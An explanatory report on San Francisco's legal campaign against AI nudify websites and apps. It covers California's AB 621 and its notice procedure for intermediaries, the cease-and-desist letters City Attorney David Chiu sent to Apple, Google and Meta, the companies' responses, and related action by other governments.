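ClothOff, which had almost 27 million visits in the first half of 2024, is a good test of whether the closures lasted. It appears to be the app from the Almendralejo case. O'Brien and Hadero did not name that app, but they quoted its promise to "undress any photo", and the city says ClothOff advertised itself the same way. By March 2025, all the ClothOff addresses in the suit appeared to be dead.

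ClothOff, the city's best-known target, kept operating. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which would have made little sense if the service had closed. The authority identified that company as one based in the British Virgin Islands, whereas the city had identified it as Sol Ecom. Both could be right if Sol Ecom handled only part of the business or if ClothOff changed hands. But the city may also have named the wrong company, and a default judgment against Sol Ecom would not settle the question, because nobody would have contested the claim.

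Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined Itai Tech, a British company, £50,000 in November 2025 because its nudify site lacked proper age checks to keep children from viewing pornography. Ofcom's case was much simpler than San Francisco's because the regulator did not have to show that anyone had shared a fake nude, or even that making one was illegal. But the fine did not directly help the women in the pictures, since a nudify site could comply with the age-check rule and continue making fake nudes of adults without their consent.

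The closures don't seem to have reduced demand much either. The 4% rise in visits that Indicator found at ten leading sites came after most of the closures in this case. The figure can't show where the closed sites' customers went, but people could clearly still find nudify websites.

### How the early forecast held up

Riana Pfefferkorn told O'Brien and Hadero in August 2024 that the case would be hard to win against so many defendants abroad. Default judgments, with orders to the companies they depended on, might still close some of the sites.

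Pfefferkorn was right that the operators would be hard to reach. Eighteen months later, only two were known to have settled, both in the United States, and the city was still waiting for its first default judgments. She was also right that outside companies could close sites whose owners the city couldn't reach, but some acted much earlier than she expected, and without a court order.

The part of the forecast about default judgments remains untested. It matters most for Itai Tech and Defirex, the two operators with no reported closures in March 2025. Their sites could also go offline if a judge grants the orders the city wants and the registrars and hosts obey them.

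## How did the case reach the app stores and wider deepfake policy?

The registrars that took down sites during the San Francisco case did so voluntarily. City Attorney David Chiu wanted a law that would make it risky for such companies to refuse, and California's governor signed one, AB 621, on 13 October 2025. Nine months later, Chiu used its wording and penalties to press Apple and Google over apps in their stores.

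### Why Chiu wanted a new law

Chiu sponsored AB 621, which in California means he promoted the bill from outside the legislature, while legislators Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Marc Berman wrote and carried it. Six years earlier, Berman had written the law that created section 1708.86 of the Civil Code, one of the four laws the city relies on against every operator. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored that earlier law, mainly to protect celebrities, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Deepfake pornography* (2025). The committee also described San Francisco's lawsuit as part of the background to AB 621.

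Chiu told lawmakers that the existing law had two main gaps. The penalties were too small to deter anyone, and the law "does not apply to entities that facilitate the operation of such websites", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025) quotes him. Apple or Google could use the second statement against him if the city ever sought penalties for something they did before AB 621 took effect on 1 January 2026.

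### Who is liable under AB 621

The new section 1708.86 in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) covers anyone who creates and intentionally discloses a sexual deepfake, or intentionally discloses one that somebody else made. The person must have known, or reasonably should have known, that the individual shown did not consent or was a minor. The bill adds anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" either kind of conduct.

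The law is stricter with a "deepfake pornography service", which it defines as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create this material. It treats the operator as creating and intentionally disclosing the images, so a prosecutor no longer has to show that the user passed them on. This largely deals with a weak point in the 2024 suit, the case of a man who uploads a colleague's photograph and keeps the fake nude to himself. The law also presumes that the operator knew the woman hadn't consented, unless the operator can produce her express written consent, and telling users to get permission first is not a defence.

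The legislature declared that these provisions on deepfake pornography services only clarify existing law. This declaration helps the city argue that section 1708.86 already covered nudify websites in 2024, although courts do not have to accept a legislature's view of what an older law meant. The legislature did not mention the new liability for outside companies in the declaration.

### How notice to an intermediary works

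A payment processor may not know that one of its thousands of customers runs a nudify website. AB 621 gives victims and prosecutors a way to tell it:

1. The person depicted, or a public prosecutor, sends the company evidence that it is helping to keep an unlawful deepfake pornography service running. The notice must name the service, describe what the company does for it and include the sender's contact details. If the company prominently displays a customer service email address or another reporting channel, the sender has to use it.
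2. The company has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop serving the site or app. A court can allow more time for a law enforcement investigation.
3. If the company misses the deadline, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the violation. The company can still try to rebut this in court.

The presumption is useful because recklessness and knowledge are hard to prove from outside a company. Internet providers that merely carry traffic are exempt. The law also doesn't apply to conduct protected by federal law, including Section 230.

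AB 621 lets any city attorney, county counsel or district attorney sue, as well as the state attorney general, and none of them has to prove that the person depicted suffered actual harm. The penalties are much higher than those available in the 2024 suit:

| | Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | Section 1708.86 before AB 621 | Section 1708.86 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty per violation | up to $2,500 | none | $25,000, or $50,000 with malice |
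| Statutory damages for the person depicted | none | $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 with malice | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 with malice |

Statutory damages are sums a victim can choose to claim instead of proving her losses. She can also claim the defendant's profits from the images, punitive damages and legal fees. Like the UCL, AB 621 does not define what counts as one violation.

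### The opposition to AB 621

The Assembly passed AB 621 by 78 to 0 in June 2025, but the bill had a few opponents outside the legislature. California Civil Liberties Advocacy, a campaign group, raised concerns about free speech and platform liability. In reply, the Assembly privacy committee cited Erwin Chemerinsky, a legal scholar who had found no constitutional problem with a bill identical to Berman's 2019 law. His opinion is less helpful on AB 621's main addition, which is to cover companies that merely supply a service, because the earlier law did not cover them.

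TechNet, a technology industry group, had more detailed objections, which the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) reproduces. It warned that the bill did not define "a person who provides a service", so the phrase might cover electric utilities, landlords and cleaning contractors. It also said that an anonymous call to a customer service line could count as notice, but the Senate's amendments of September 2025 resolved this by adding rules on what a notice must contain and where to send it. The fear about cleaners seems exaggerated, though a data centre operator might reasonably wonder whether it is covered.

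TechNet's objection about damages is stronger. A web host that misses the 30-day deadline could owe a victim the same damages as the site that made the fake nude of her. TechNet proposed letting only public prosecutors sue service providers and seek substantial penalties. Lawmakers rejected this, so victims can sue providers themselves.

An earlier amendment matters for app stores because it narrowed the bill's definition of a deepfake pornography service. As introduced, the definition included any service that creates sexual deepfakes. In March 2025, Bauer-Kahan offered to limit it to services with that *primary purpose*. The change protects general image editors that a few customers misuse, but it also helps apps that present themselves as something more innocent.

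### Nudify apps in the official stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, found 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*. TTP used a fairly broad definition, counting apps that could show people "with minimal or no clothing". After TTP and CNBC contacted Apple, the company said it had removed 28 of the apps, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026).

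In April, TTP searched the app stores for terms like "nudify" and "undress" to test how easily users could find such apps. The searches returned 46 apps on the App Store and 49 on Google Play, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). Roughly 40% of the results let users "undress" women, and almost one in three was rated suitable for minors. Apple's search suggestions and ads had also steered users to nudify apps, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*.

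TTP estimated that the apps in its April data had 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue. Many of the apps also do ordinary photo editing, so these totals are a poor measure of how many fake nudes people made. Apple and Google usually take 15% to 30% of in-app sales, so their share of $122 million would be roughly $18 million to $37 million.

A study by Cornell and Georgetown researchers suggests that searching app stores for "nudify" misses many apps that can make fake nude images. The researchers found 420 face-swap apps in the stores and tested 155 of them, 70% of which let users put a face onto a nude image without any technical safeguard, according to TechSpot. None of the apps openly advertised itself as a nudify app, so a store reviewer who read only an app's description would have little reason to reject it.

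### The letters of July 2026

On Thursday 16 July 2026, Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight on the App Store and five on Google Play. Such a letter is a formal demand to stop, usually with a threat of legal action, but it is not legally binding. All 13 apps were marketed as face-swapping tools, but the city's investigators found that the apps could put people's faces onto explicit images or generate fake nudes.

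Chiu demanded that the companies remove the apps and stop processing payments for their developers. He also wanted recurring reviews to keep replacement apps out, and gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply. TechSpot reported that they could otherwise face civil enforcement, with penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. At that minimum, the total would be $325,000 if each app counted as one violation, a negligible sum for either company, but $250 million if the violations were counted by fake nude and there were 10,000 of them.

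Chiu's demand for recurring reviews goes further than AB 621's notice procedure, which covers services that a victim or prosecutor has already named. Recurring reviews would help because a developer can resubmit a banned app under a new name.

### Hosting, payments and the company's share

Chiu argues that Apple and Google help to sell illegal images because they host the apps, process the payments and keep part of the money. He accused them of "knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding" those sales, a phrase that closely follows the wording of AB 621. According to 9to5Mac, he told Wired that the companies had probably "made millions of dollars in fees" from apps that offer nudification. TTP's revenue estimate makes his claim plausible.

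The emphasis on payments is an attempt to avoid Section 230 by focusing on something the store does itself, which is taking customers' money and keeping a share. A claim that Apple should have kept an app out of its store looks like a claim about publishing someone else's content, and a federal judge has held that Section 230 barred claims over scam apps on Google Play.

Some court decisions support this distinction. The Assembly privacy committee cited a 2019 case in which a federal appeals court let Santa Monica stop home-rental websites from completing bookings for unregistered properties or collecting fees on them. Its closest example is a 2022 ruling by a federal trial court in California, which held that Section 230 did not protect platforms that processed payments for virtual chips in allegedly illegal casino apps. The court's reasoning is very similar to Chiu's argument, but the ruling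 does not bind other trial judges.

Getting past Section 230 might not be enough, as the committee's other example shows. A federal appeals court allowed a claim that Google had aided terrorism by sharing advertising revenue with the Islamic State group, but the case failed because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts to show a violation of anti-terrorism law. San Francisco would likewise have to show that the stores' help amounted to facilitating or aiding.

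The primary-purpose test could make this hard. Apple can argue that a face-swap app exists to put people's faces into film scenes or onto their friends' bodies. If a court agrees, the app is not a deepfake pornography service, so neither the 30-day presumption nor the rule that treats an operator as disclosing every image applies. The city would again need to show that somebody disclosed an image. AB 621 defines "disclose" as publishing, making available or distributing "to the public", which hardly fits an image on one user's phone.

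The city's best answer is the apps' own marketing. According to 9to5Mac, the website of one app with more than a million downloads offered image styles such as "bikini queen curvy" and "cinematic intimacy". Another promised "free and uncensored" videos. This marketing is suggestive, but data on what users actually make would be stronger evidence.

Even if the payments argument succeeds, Chiu might not get the order he wants. A judge could find that Section 230 protects hosting an app but not processing its payments. Apple might then have to stop taking payments for the app but could still offer it.

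### What Apple and Google did

Google said it had removed all five Android apps, suspended hundreds of apps with nudification features, and restricted related search terms.

Apple removed three of the eight apps at issue in its store and began terminating their developers' accounts. It told 9to5Mac that it was also talking to four other developers and might remove their apps if they did not fix breaches of its rules. Apple did not say what it had decided about the eighth app. It said its rules had always prohibited nudification apps and that it had proactively rejected many.

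The quick removals make a lawsuit over these apps less likely. A company that stops serving an app within 30 days avoids AB 621's presumption, and Google appears to have done so almost at once. Apple's position depends on what happened to the other five apps. The city could still try to prove, without the presumption, that either company acted knowingly or recklessly before the letters arrived.

Chiu's deadline expired on 13 August 2026. His office does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or settlement with either company since then, nor have the companies published a formal answer. In December, Jenna Sherman of the campaign group UltraViolet, citing a Wired investigation, wrote that the stores still hosted a network of over 400 apps that could make sexual deepfakes. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) also put the companies' combined revenue from nudify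 apps at $3.9 billion, based on a later TTP report. That figure is more than 30 times TTP's April estimate and includes Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, so it does not measure the nudify trade alone.

### The letter to Meta

Chiu next turned to advertising, writing to Meta on 9 September 2026 about 332 ads on Facebook and Instagram that TTP said contained apparent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Of these, 298 led to AI image or video apps, and TTP confirmed that 182 promoted apps that could "nudify" people or put them into sex videos. TTP had reported 129 active ads to Meta, which replied that 73 did not break its advertising rules.

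Chiu (2026), in *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, again gave the company 28 days to respond, but this time he relied on a federal law that requires online services to report apparent child sexual exploitation once they know about it. He suggested that failing to report it might also violate the UCL. The city's 2024 lawsuit against the websites also used the UCL to borrow violations of other laws. Chiu did not cite AB 621.

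### Did other governments follow San Francisco?

The main federal law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, originated independently of the lawsuit. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, two months before Chiu sued, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes publishing NCII a crime, including AI-made images, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not ban the tools used to make them.

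Other officials have acted against intermediaries and AI companies, but there is little evidence that they were copying San Francisco. Before AB 621 became law, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had joined other states in pressing companies to limit deepfake pornography, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*. In January 2026, Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over images made with Grok. His office had opened an investigation because of a surge of such images, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).

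Others were already campaigning about nudify apps in the app stores when Chiu took up the issue. Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Apple about the apps in April 2026. On 19 May, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, announced that it had joined 55 civil society groups, in a coalition led by UltraViolet Action, in urging state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. Chiu is not a state attorney general, but he did part of what the coalition wanted when he sent his letters two months later. No public evidence shows that the coalition prompted them.

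Later measures are just as hard to trace to San Francisco's lawsuit. In June 2026, the US Justice Department seized two websites that it accused of publishing deepfake nudes of famous women. More website seizures followed in New York in September, and Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok in November. That month, US senators warned Apple and other technology companies to crack down on nudify apps or face action from Congress, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026). The Grok scandal and TTP's reports also came after Chiu's lawsuit, and they are at least as likely as the lawsuit to have prompted these measures.
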